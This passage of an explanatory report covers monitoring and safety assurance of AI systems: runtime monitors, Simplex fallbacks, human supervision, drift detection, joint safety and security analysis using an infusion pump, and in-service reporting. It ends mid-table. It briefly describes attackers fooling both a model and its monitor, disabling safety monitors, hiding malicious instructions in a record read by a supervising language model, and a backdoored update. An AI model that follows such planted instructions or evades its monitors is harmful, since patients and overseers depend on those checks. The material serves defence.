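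A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. A novelty monitor might catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it would not be expected to flag a sign that appears often in the training data, even if the model failed to learn it.

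Uncertainty monitors raise an alarm when the model's output is uncertain. The ones that need the least computation use the model's own confidence, so they miss errors made with high confidence. Others use an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and reject an output if the models' outputs differ. But models trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that has a statistical guarantee. Developers take n labelled examples that the model was not trained on and give each a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and, for a permitted error rate α, use as the threshold the score at position

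⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and an error rate of 1 percent, this is the 990th score. Suppose it is 0.97. The software then lists every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 3 percent. If the model is 90 percent sure that an object is a statue and gives 8 percent to a pedestrian and 2 percent to a lamp post, the list contains the statue and the pedestrian, and the planner can leave enough room for a person.

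The list contains the correct label in at least 99 percent of cases on average, however poor the model is. This guarantee holds only if the new pictures come from the same conditions as the examples, so it can fail after a distribution shift or under attack. It also doesn't apply to each group separately. If wheelchair users appear in 0.5 percent of pictures, the list could omit the correct label for all of them and still meet the 99 percent target.

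Plausibility monitors check outputs against physics and other sensors. If a pedestrian's reported position jumps eight metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the person would have to move at 288 kilometres an hour, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A monitor can also compare the camera with lidar and raise an alarm if laser pulses bounce off something where the camera software reports an empty road. The monitor will miss errors that are consistent over time and between sensors, such as labelling a motionless pedestrian as a statue in every frame.

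### The FAME experiment

A monitor can also enforce formal rules, which safety engineers write in a precise mathematical notation. Yang and Wang call their version FAME, for Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. One of their example rules is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8)).

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". The rule therefore requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away. Software translates such a rule into a small program that checks the detector's output. In the experiment, this program used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's processor time.

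The monitor raised an alarm in 29 (93.5 percent) of the 31 difficult scenarios in which the detector silently broke its rule. Because there were only 31 such scenarios, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 79 to 99 percent. In the glare scenario, for example, the monitor detected that a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the detector's output without leaving the area.

In both scenarios the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, and no rule covered that mistake. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that forbids labelling a pedestrian as a statue. However, their formula depends on what the object really is, which is known only in a simulator. In a real car, another sensor would have to identify the pedestrian.

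There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. Yang and Wang calculate with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6 percent of scenarios. If each scenario lasted 30 seconds, though, the whole test lasted 50 minutes, and the 3/p rule would exclude only rates above 3.6 false alarms an hour.

The experiment tested one detector and one family of rules in simulation. It counted a failure only when the detector broke the same rule the monitor was checking, so the 93.5 percent is not the share of all dangerous errors that FAME would catch. The rule applies to objects the detector has classified as pedestrians, so a person the detector never finds might not trigger it.

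### How many alarms are real?

Dangerous errors are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector makes one dangerous error in 100,000 frames. The monitor catches 95 percent of these errors and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other frames. In 100,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

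0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.0094,

or fewer than one in 100. At ten frames a second, the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so there are about 36 false alarms an hour and one real alarm roughly every three hours.

Some monitors raise far more false alarms than this. Dario and colleagues give 1 percent as an example threshold for each of their four picture properties. If each threshold independently flagged 1 percent of ordinary pictures, the monitor would reject 3.9 percent of them, or about 1,400 an hour at ten frames a second. They therefore evaluate a monitor by how many safe pictures it rejects, as well as how many dangerous ones it catches and misses.

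Whether 36 false alarms an hour are acceptable depends on how the system responds. Passengers may hardly notice if the car only eases off the accelerator for a second, but if it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it. Suppose one in 10,000 unnecessary emergency stops causes a rear-end collision, and one in 1,000 dangerous detection errors would cause a collision if nothing corrected it. The monitor causes 0.0036 collisions an hour and prevents about 0.00034, so the car would have fewer collisions without it. However, the collisions it prevents may be much more serious, since they could involve pedestrians.

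Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row. But a reflection that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably still be there in the next, so three false alarms in a row would occur much more often than the once in 28,000 hours expected if frames were independent. Waiting for two more frames also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres.

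### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor can correctly detect an error and still fail to prevent an accident. A car avoids an obstacle at distance d only if

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d,

where v is its speed, t is the time from the start of the error until the brakes work, and a is the deceleration.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, and glare hides a pedestrian standing in its lane 30 metres ahead. The monitor raises an alarm after ten missed frames, which takes one second. The brakes engage 0.3 seconds later and slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car travels 18.1 metres before it starts to brake and would need another 13.8 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 18 kilometres an hour. If the monitor raised the alarm after five missed frames, the car would stop about five metres short of the pedestrian.

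Yang and Wang's detection rate does not account for this, because they counted alarms rather than avoided collisions. To show that a monitor works in time, testers would have to let the alarm control the brakes and measure where the car stops.

### The Simplex architecture

The monitor also needs a fallback that it can safely switch to. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a widely used design for this, the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers can verify. At each moment, the system goes through these steps:

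1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If so, the system carries out the action.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the simple controller.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Checking that the proposed action causes no immediate harm is not enough. A car driving at 60 kilometres an hour towards a wall 15 metres away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. If the system starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leads to another recoverable state, it remains recoverable indefinitely, whatever the complex controller proposes.

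Perception Simplex applies this idea to cars whose trained software may overlook an obstacle. Its safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm. It only has to establish that something is there, which is easier than identifying it. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the safety layer would be certain to detect a crate half a metre tall within 30 metres. The stopping formula then gives the highest safe speed. With a delay of 0.8 seconds and the same brakes as before, it is about 56 kilometres an hour.

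This design is too cautious to be practical. It ignores lane markings, so it may brake for an obstacle in the next lane, and its only response is to stop completely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer receives lane positions from the trained software and brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. For obstacles in adjacent lanes, it only releases the accelerator. It also sends the planner the location of the overlooked obstacle, so that the planner can find a way around it before the safety layer has to brake.

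Bansal and colleagues say that safety standards prohibit safety layers from using unverified outputs of this kind, but argue that a layer may use an output if it neither influences nor depends on the function the layer protects. In the software they used, lane detection meets this condition for obstacle detection. An image-processing step that prepares pictures for the obstacle detector does not, because an error in that step could disable the detector and the safety layer together.

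The researchers tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each set-up. To simulate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the trained software alone crashed in every run, while neither Simplex version crashed. With an obstacle close by in the next lane, none of the set-ups crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs and Synergistic Simplex completed seven. The trained software in CARLA could not accept instructions from the safety layer, so the researchers tested those instructions in a different simulator, where the car found a way around the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested the lane information and the instructions together.

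The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that lane detection is correct, and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps onto the road. Using lane information also increases the risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone makes the car's plan unsafe in 20 percent of cases, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so in 50 percent, and a lane error misleads the safety layer in 40 percent. If both functions fail, the plan is unsafe in 60 percent of cases without a safety layer, 20 percent with Perception Simplex, and 36 percent with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk because wrong lane positions endanger a car anyway, and neither design guarantees safety in that case.

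Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A robot holding a patient above a bed, for example, should lower the patient before it stops. Handling such cases makes the fallback controller more complicated and harder to verify.

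### When the monitor fails with the model

A monitor's detection rate in a test can be misleading if the test errors differ from those in service. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of a detector's errors when testers insert them at random. In service, 30 percent of the detector's errors come from glare, which also blinds the monitor's camera. If the monitor catches none of these and still catches 95 percent of the rest, its detection rate drops to 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5 percent. It then misses about a third of all errors, nearly seven times the share it missed in the test.

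Separate components can share a cause of failure in less obvious ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant parts may share things such as software, communication, calibration and power supplies. In the Synergistic Simplex tests, lane detection and obstacle detection used the same camera and lidar data. Neither depended on the other's output, which satisfies the condition in the proof, but a fault in the shared data could still affect both.

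Shared training data can cause the same problem even when the hardware is separate. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs because the training data contain too few of them, a monitor trained on the same pictures may also handle them badly. The geometric algorithm in Perception Simplex avoids this weakness because it does not learn from examples.

An attacker can look for an input that fools both the model and the monitor, and researchers have defeated many detectors of adversarial inputs this way. Adversarial examples can also look like ordinary inputs from inside the operational design domain, so monitors that check the domain or novelty may miss them. Dario and colleagues assign the task of catching them to monitors of the model's internal values or outputs. A laser can defeat a lidar safety layer by hiding a pedestrian from the lidar. An attacker could also cause false alarms to activate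 the fallback.

These problems are particularly serious when one language model supervises another. Suppose a hospital uses a second model to check summaries of patient records. If both models learned from similar text, they may misread the same abbreviation. If the second model reads the original record, it also reads any malicious instruction hidden there. A conventional program that compares the drugs in the summary with the allergies in the hospital database would check much less, but it would not follow that instruction, and its errors would have different causes from the models' errors.

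### People as monitors

Companies often rely on people to catch the errors that software misses. People can recognise a dangerous situation that no engineer wrote a rule for, but they are not good at watching for rare events. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

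A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this can combine with the other weaknesses of monitors. An Uber test car with automated driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's investigation, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose task was to supervise the software, was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

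An attentive driver would have had time to stop. But even an attentive supervisor who takes over only after an alarm needs time to look up, understand the situation and react. If this takes three seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 42 metres before the supervisor acts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that supervisors may lack the information or authority they need. They can also make the wrong decision when they have more time. For example, a remote worker gave a stationary Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

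False alarms make human supervision worse. In the earlier example, a supervisor would receive about 105 false alarms for each real one. A supervisor who ignored every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time, but would miss every dangerous error the monitor caught.

Human supervision is more promising when events unfold slowly and the person has a separate way to check them. If pressure in a chemical reactor takes 20 minutes to reach its limit, an operator who needs two minutes to read a mechanical gauge and close a valve has plenty of time.

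### Tracking risk over months

Some failures develop too slowly for a monitor that checks one input at a time. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the growth of plants around an agricultural robot. The plants look almost the same from one day to the next, but after several months they may look very different from the training data.

Statistical process control, a method from factory quality control, can detect some of these changes. Suppose scan software normally flags an average of 20 out of 200 scans a day. The standard deviation from random variation is about 4.2 scans, so an alarm limit set three standard deviations above the average is about 33 scans. If a new scanner raises the average to 26, the daily count takes nearly two weeks on average to exceed the limit. Combining 25 days of data makes the same change obvious, because the total is about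 seven standard deviations above normal.

However, the hospital cannot tell from a change in the number of flagged scans whether the software has become less accurate. The hospital may be treating more patients with tumours. To measure the error rate, the hospital needs labelled data, in this case confirmed diagnoses.

Repeated checks also create false alarms. If a hospital tests every day whether the error rate has risen, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tests is 99 percent. Statisticians have developed methods that limit the overall probability of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

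One such method works like a bet. Suppose the software may miss at most 1 percent of tumours, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 3 percent. It starts with a score of 1. For each confirmed tumour, it multiplies the score by 3 if the software missed it and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, if the software found it. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1,

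so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5 percent. If the miss rate is really 3 percent, the score typically reaches 20 after about 230 confirmed tumours. A hospital that confirms ten a week would need about five months.

The main limitation is therefore the cost of labels. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones and still limits the false-alarm rate. The general idea is to have a second model estimate the error rate across all cases, then use the true labels to correct that estimate. If the second model estimates that 2 percent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, but 200 checked cases show that its estimates are on average one percentage point too low, the corrected error rate is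 3 percent. This corrected rate is precise only if the second model is usually right, because otherwise 200 cases are too few to determine the correction.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not the delay in detecting a real problem. It also requires a representative sample of labels. If doctors order biopsies only for patients whose scans the software has flagged, the tumours it missed will not appear among the labels, and the measured miss rate could be zero. The hospital would also have to check some unflagged patients, for instance by having a second radiologist read a random sample of their scans.

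An alarm about a long-term change also requires a different response from one about a single frame. A fallback can take over during a few seconds of glare, but it cannot make a model reliable again after its surroundings have changed permanently. Hodge and colleagues note that developers may have to retrain both the model and its novelty monitor and revise the safety case. If they retrained only the model, the old monitor would keep raising alarms about inputs the new model can handle.

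## How can safety and security risks be analysed together?

Engineers who revise a safety case after retraining a model have to consider attacks as well as ordinary errors. In many organisations, safety engineers estimate how often parts fail, while a separate team of security analysts works out what an attacker could do.

### Why the two fields grew apart

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. The two tasks need different reasoning. Safety engineers usually try to reduce the average loss, while security analysts try to reduce the largest loss an opponent could cause (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*).

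Safety and security teams also differ in culture and organisation. Safety engineers value openness and assume that operators mean well, while security specialists accept secrecy as a legitimate protection, according to *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019). The teams often work in different places, and security teams tend to be smaller, so their members may be unable to attend every safety meeting.

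A safety process does not automatically cover attacks. US medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress added legislation in 2022. Qi and colleagues say these measures were necessary because the existing risk assessments had not reliably included security.

### One method or two?

Bloomfield and colleagues sum up the case for analysing safety and security together in their subtitle, "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe". Designers of safety systems used to rely on custom-built equipment and on an "air gap", the absence of any connection to outside networks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the air gap is often a myth and that safety systems now contain ordinary commercial computers and network equipment. An attacker may therefore be able to disable a safeguard that the safety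 analysis relies on, so an accident may be more likely than the analysis assumed, even though the hazards are the same.

Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. A blog post from Imperial College London mentions the objection that insecure components can be used safely if the design limits what they can affect. For example, an insecure entertainment screen with no connection to the brakes cannot cause a crash by sending them commands. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) interprets the slogan more narrowly, as a warning that a security weakness can defeat a safety argument.

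Johnson and Kelly argue that unified methods for safety and security ignore real differences between the two professions, and that none has found wide use. In their alternative, independent co-assurance, each team keeps its own methods and experts, and the teams exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) applies this idea to an existing safety standard and an existing security standard. For example, if security analysts at a hospital discovered a way to alter laboratory results, they would tell the safety engineers, who would work out which treatments could become dangerous.

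Qi and colleagues also warn against treating safety and security as the same problem. A team focused mainly on determined attackers may reject an inexpensive filter because they could get around it, even if it would prevent many accidents, while a team focused mainly on accidents may overlook attackers altogether.

Both sides want security findings to change the safety argument, and they disagree mostly about how to organise the work. Separate teams can succeed if each knows what information the other needs. Otherwise, security analysts might find an attack that disables two safeguards at once but not report it as urgent, because they don't know that the safety engineers treated those safeguards as independent.

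### Four ways to look for an overdose

Suppose a hospital gives a patient morphine through an infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. AI software reads her record and recommends a rate, and a nurse approves it. Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, so a separate monitor halts the pump if she breathes too slowly. This example and its numbers are invented.

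Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. The harm here is death or brain damage, and the hazard is that the pump delivers more morphine than the patient can tolerate. Threat analysis starts from possible attackers, such as an extortionist who has broken into the hospital's network or an employee who can edit patient records. Analysts ask what each attacker wants and can reach. Some threats, such as theft of records, may never create the hazard but still matter for security.

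In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the parts one at a time and work out how each could fail and what would happen next. For example, the pump's motor could run too fast, the breathing sensor could slip off, or the model could advise too high a rate. This works well for faults in single parts, but it can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. Suppose the software reads the patient's record every hour on the hour, as specified. If the laboratory enters a worrying kidney result at 10:05, the pump keeps running at the old rate until 11:00, although no part has failed.

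System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, focuses on control instead. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they then ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. With the last question, analysts can find the problem with the hourly update, because the command to run at the old rate continues after it has become unsafe.

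Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec. Analysts still look for dangerous commands, but they also consider deliberate causes of each one. The kidney result might arrive late because a computer is slow or because someone is blocking the message. Analysts can see that late results are dangerous before they know who might want to delay them. Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, use a related approach that separates the effect of an error from its cause.

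There is some evidence that this wider view finds additional hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised hazards in its social and organisational setting. But Johnson and Kelly cite a study of a real car system in which STPA-Sec was most useful during concept development and was insufficient on its own. A systematic method of finding hazards may still miss some, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case cannot give high assurance without one.

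### The same overdose from an error and from an attack

The patient's kidneys are failing. Healthy kidneys remove the active substances that the body makes from morphine, but in this patient these substances build up, so she can tolerate only 1 milligram an hour.

In the first version of the accident, the laboratory result in the patient's record is correct, but the model's training data included very few patients with kidney failure. The model recommends 4 milligrams an hour, as it would for most people of her age and weight. The nurse has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations from the model and approves this one.

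In the second version, the model handles kidney failure well, but an attacker has replaced her laboratory result with a normal one. The model advises 4 milligrams an hour, which would be correct for the patient described in the record. The nurse checks the recommendation against the record and finds nothing wrong.

The pump receives the same command in both versions, but many safeguards work in only one of them.

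| Safeguard | Model error | Tampered laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| More training data on kidney failure | Makes the error less likely | No effect |
| Novelty monitor that flags unusual patients | May raise an alarm | No alarm, because the altered record looks ordinary |
| Digital signature on laboratory results | No effect, because the result is genuine | Reveals the change, unless the attacker can also forge the signature |
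| Nurse recalculates the rate from the record | Can reveal the error | No effect, because the calculation uses the false result |
| General pump limit of 10 milligrams an hour | No effect | No effect |
| Personal limit that a pharmacist sets from the original laboratory report | Blocks the overdose | Blocks the overdose, unless the attacker can change the limit |
| Breathing monitor that halts the pump | Stops the overdose if it reacts in time | Stops the overdose if it reacts in time, unless the attacker can disable it |

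The personal limit and the breathing monitor can stop both overdoses because they check the dose or the patient without relying on the model or the altered record. The nurse is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests, as human supervisors of automation often are. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) adds that such supervisors can lose skills they no longer practise.

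### Putting faults and attacks in one diagram

A fault tree shows which combinations of events lead to an accident, and an attack tree shows which combinations of steps an attacker has to complete. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) combines them into attack-fault trees, using the example of a drone that crashes into a person. One possible cause is that the drone loses its control messages, which could happen because of a poor connection or because an attacker identifies the components that receive messages and floods them with traffic. The paper therefore attaches the attack tree to the fault tree at the point where messages get lost.

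Similarly, a tree for the infusion pump would have a model error and a tampered record as two causes of wrong advice. In either case, the patient receives an overdose only if the nurse approves the advice and the breathing monitor fails. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 recommendations, the nurse approves 20 percent of it, and the monitor fails in 1 percent of emergencies. If these events are independent, the probability of an accidental overdose is

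0.001 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in 500,000 recommendations.

Now suppose an attacker succeeds in half of all attempts to alter a record, and the nurse always approves the advice because it matches the record. If the monitor still fails only 1 percent of the time, each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to an overdose. But if the monitor is on the same network and the attacker disables it in 80 percent of successful attempts, the chance is about 40 percent.

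Moving the monitor to separate hardware with no network connection would bring the probability back to 0.5 percent. The accident rate would stay the same, so safety engineers who considered only random faults would have no reason to request the change. Security analysts might not request it either if they did not know how much the safety case depends on the monitor.

The tree does not show how often someone will attempt an attack. Pekaric and colleagues use a public score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw within a year of its disclosure. They leave out detailed attacker profiles, partly because inaccurate profiles could create a false sense of security. The score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so it is weak evidence about an employee with a grudge against one hospital. It also covers only catalogued software flaws, so analysts would need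 other evidence for attacks that exploit a trained model's errors.

Large trees are also hard to draw by hand. Pekaric and colleagues developed software that generates them semi-automatically from the system's components and data flows and can update them during operation. Experts in a user study considered the software relevant and practical, but this does not show that it prevents accidents. Johnson and Kelly write that dependencies are hard to represent with methods based on fault trees. In the pump example, a tree that left out the shared network would understate the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 80.

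### When safety and security measures conflict

Safeguards against accidents can create opportunities for attackers. Someone who sends the pump false breathing data could make it stop. If the pump is delivering morphine, this would leave the patient in pain. But some intensive care patients need a continuous drug infusion to maintain their blood pressure, and a sudden stop can be fatal for them. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in infrastructure such as power grids, where attackers could exploit AI-driven protective systems to amplify a disturbance.

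One solution is to require two independent signals before the pump stops, so that an attacker has to falsify both. However, the pump will then miss more real emergencies. If a breathing sensor and a blood-oxygen sensor each miss 1 percent of emergencies independently, a pump that waits for both will miss about 2 percent. Designers can reduce this risk by letting either signal lower the morphine rate and call a nurse, and requiring both only for a complete stop. For a drug that the patient cannot do without, the fallback should instead be a rate that a clinician approved beforehand.

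Security patches conflict with safety approval because they run on different timescales. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, say that cyber risks change the traditional tempo of engineering. Johnson and Kelly observe that several major patches may appear in less time than engineers need to repeat a safety analysis. For example, if the analysis takes three months and an important patch appears every month, the software is about three patches behind when it is approved.

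Installing every patch immediately would also be dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of computers worldwide, including some in hospitals. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this outage as an example of a system failure, in which unexpected interactions between components cause problems.

Designers can ease the conflict by separating the pump's network software from the software that controls the dose. If engineers have shown that faults on the network side cannot affect the dose, they can patch that side after a short check that the separation still holds. Until a patch is ready, the hospital can disconnect the pump from the network and let nurses enter the rate by hand, although this brings back the risk of typing errors. A weakness in the model is harder to correct quickly, since retraining can change its advice for every patient. The hospital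 may have to switch off the AI advice until the new version passes its tests.

Access control creates a third conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls can interfere with the reliability and availability that safety requires, and that some compromises may be necessary. A password on the pump keeps strangers from changing a dose, but it can delay a doctor when a patient stops breathing. If the pump locks after three wrong passwords, an attacker could deliberately lock out the staff.

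Hospitals can resolve this with emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. In the example, anyone at the bedside could stop the morphine without a password, but only an authorised clinician could increase it. A doctor without this authorisation could override the restriction in an emergency, and the pump would record the override and alert a supervisor. Someone could misuse this access, but they would have to be at the bedside and would leave a record. An override that worked over the network would lose much of this protection.

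### Security claims in a safety case

Analysts then have to incorporate their results into the safety case, which consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Bloomfield and colleagues outline one for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. Its main claim is that the device in use delivers an acceptable service. To support this, the manufacturer has to show that the device is acceptable now and will remain so. Showing that it is acceptable now depends on further claims, for instance that staff have the right training, that the settings are correct, and that the delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one.

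Security changes much of this structure. The manufacturer has to state which attackers the device should withstand, and add a claim that the device does not leak information that would help an attacker. The claim about the future has to cover malicious events as well as worn parts, and allow for attackers becoming more capable during the device's life. The claim that the delivered device matches the tested one becomes more important, because someone could tamper with the device during delivery. The evidence also needs protection, since a compromised testing tool might not report the faults it finds.

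For an AI component, the manufacturer also has to decide how much the case should rely on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe options ranging from trying to show that the model itself is trustworthy to relying entirely on the safeguards around it. A manufacturer who relied only on the pump's safeguards would have to show that the patient is safe even if all the model's advice is wrong. Such a case would also cover an attacker who controls the model but cannot reach the safeguards. However, strict safeguards may block some unusual doses that patients need.

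A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case, and engineers often write it as a clause beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". In another example, the training data for a model that predicts wind may not include local wind patterns around tall buildings. In a third, wind conditions change over time without the pilot noticing.

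Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. If they can do none of these, they should record it as a remaining doubt so that the regulator can decide whether it is acceptable. For the infusion pump, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's advice is accurate | Unless the patient has kidney failure | Narrow the claim and switch off the advice for these patients |
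| The breathing monitor stops an overdose | Unless an attacker disables it over the network | Change the design so that the monitor has no network connection |
| The nurse notices wrong advice | Unless the nurse has come to trust the software too much | Test nurses with planted errors, and give their approval less weight if they miss many |
| Laboratory results are genuine | Unless an employee with valid access changes them | Require a second person to confirm changes, and record the risk that two people collude |

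Such a record is useful only if someone looks hard for doubts. Gohar and colleagues warn that people searching for defeaters are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. They also mention several aviation incidents that other researchers have linked in part to flawed assurance cases. One fallacy they list is treating the absence of known faults as evidence that a system is healthy. The security equivalent would be claiming that a pump is secure because nobody is known to have attacked it.

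Gohar and colleagues sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories, which reviewers can use as a checklist of common mistakes. Few safety cases are public, so the list comes from only six safety arguments in ten papers. It cannot show how frequent each mistake is, and it may not include new kinds of attack.

A detailed safety case can also help an attacker. Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent argument for certification reveals the system's weaknesses. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by publishing the main argument and showing the exploitable details only to regulators and independent assessors. The public would then have to trust those assessors on the details.

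### How shared models and suppliers spread a failure

A safety case for one hospital can omit the risk that arises when many hospitals use the same software. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different dosing model, and each model has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault on a given day. On average, one hospital has a fault each day. If the faults are independent, the probability that ten or more hospitals are affected on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one hospital a day, but each day there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are affected at once and could no longer send patients to each other.

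An attacker who compromises one model, software library or update service may reach every organisation that depends on it. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode exposure. Buying from different suppliers helps only if their products are really different, because two suppliers may build on the same underlying model.

A failure can also spread between organisations that do not use the same software. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident reports and notices from suppliers. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An employee who is short of time accepts the recommendation, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the same false information and delays the recovery, even though the grid operator's own equipment may work correctly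 throughout.

There is little direct evidence of how often failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues say that such spread is difficult to observe and that the evidence for it is sparse. Only 23 of the 226 sources in their review dealt with it, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. These counts reflect what researchers have published, not how common the events are.

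Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. If five of the 100 hospitals receive an update first, an obvious fault affects only those five. A backdoor that activates on a later date would pass this trial, so hospitals also need a quick way to return to the previous version and safeguards that do not come from the same supplier. A list of every dataset, model and library in a product, known as an AI bill of materials, can help hospitals check whether a compromised component affects them. But Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for making these lists immature and stress that knowing where a component came from does not prove that it behaves safely.

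Shared software also has an advantage, because hospitals can learn from each other's failures. If a dangerous error appears about once every 100 weeks at a single hospital, 100 hospitals that pool their reports will see it about once a week, and one correction can then protect them all.

The harm from a shared fault depends on how quickly people act on it. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone contains it, including the time people need to confirm the alarm and agree on a response. Suppose a monitor detects a faulty update within a minute, but the hospitals and the supplier take six hours to decide to withdraw it. If each of the 100 hospitals follows 20 recommendations an hour from the faulty version, they will have followed 12,000 by then. A faster monitor would hardly reduce that number, but an agreement that lets each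 hospital switch off the advice itself could reduce it considerably.

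## What must be monitored and reported once a system is in service?

A hospital can switch off faulty AI advice only after somebody has noticed the fault. Runtime monitors check single outputs as they appear, but many faults become visible only when people compare months of records from many hospitals or cars. In-service monitoring means collecting and reviewing data on performance and incidents after deployment. It is useful only if people repair the faults it reveals and check that the repairs worked.

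### From the first record to a checked repair

The operator is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, power company or robotaxi service. It shares monitoring and reporting with the manufacturer. Neither can do this work alone, because the operator sees what happens to patients or passengers, while the manufacturer understands the software.

| Step | Who is usually responsible | Data they need |
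|---|---|---|
| Record operation | The manufacturer builds the recorder, and the operator keeps the records | Inputs, outputs, software version, and what people did with each output |
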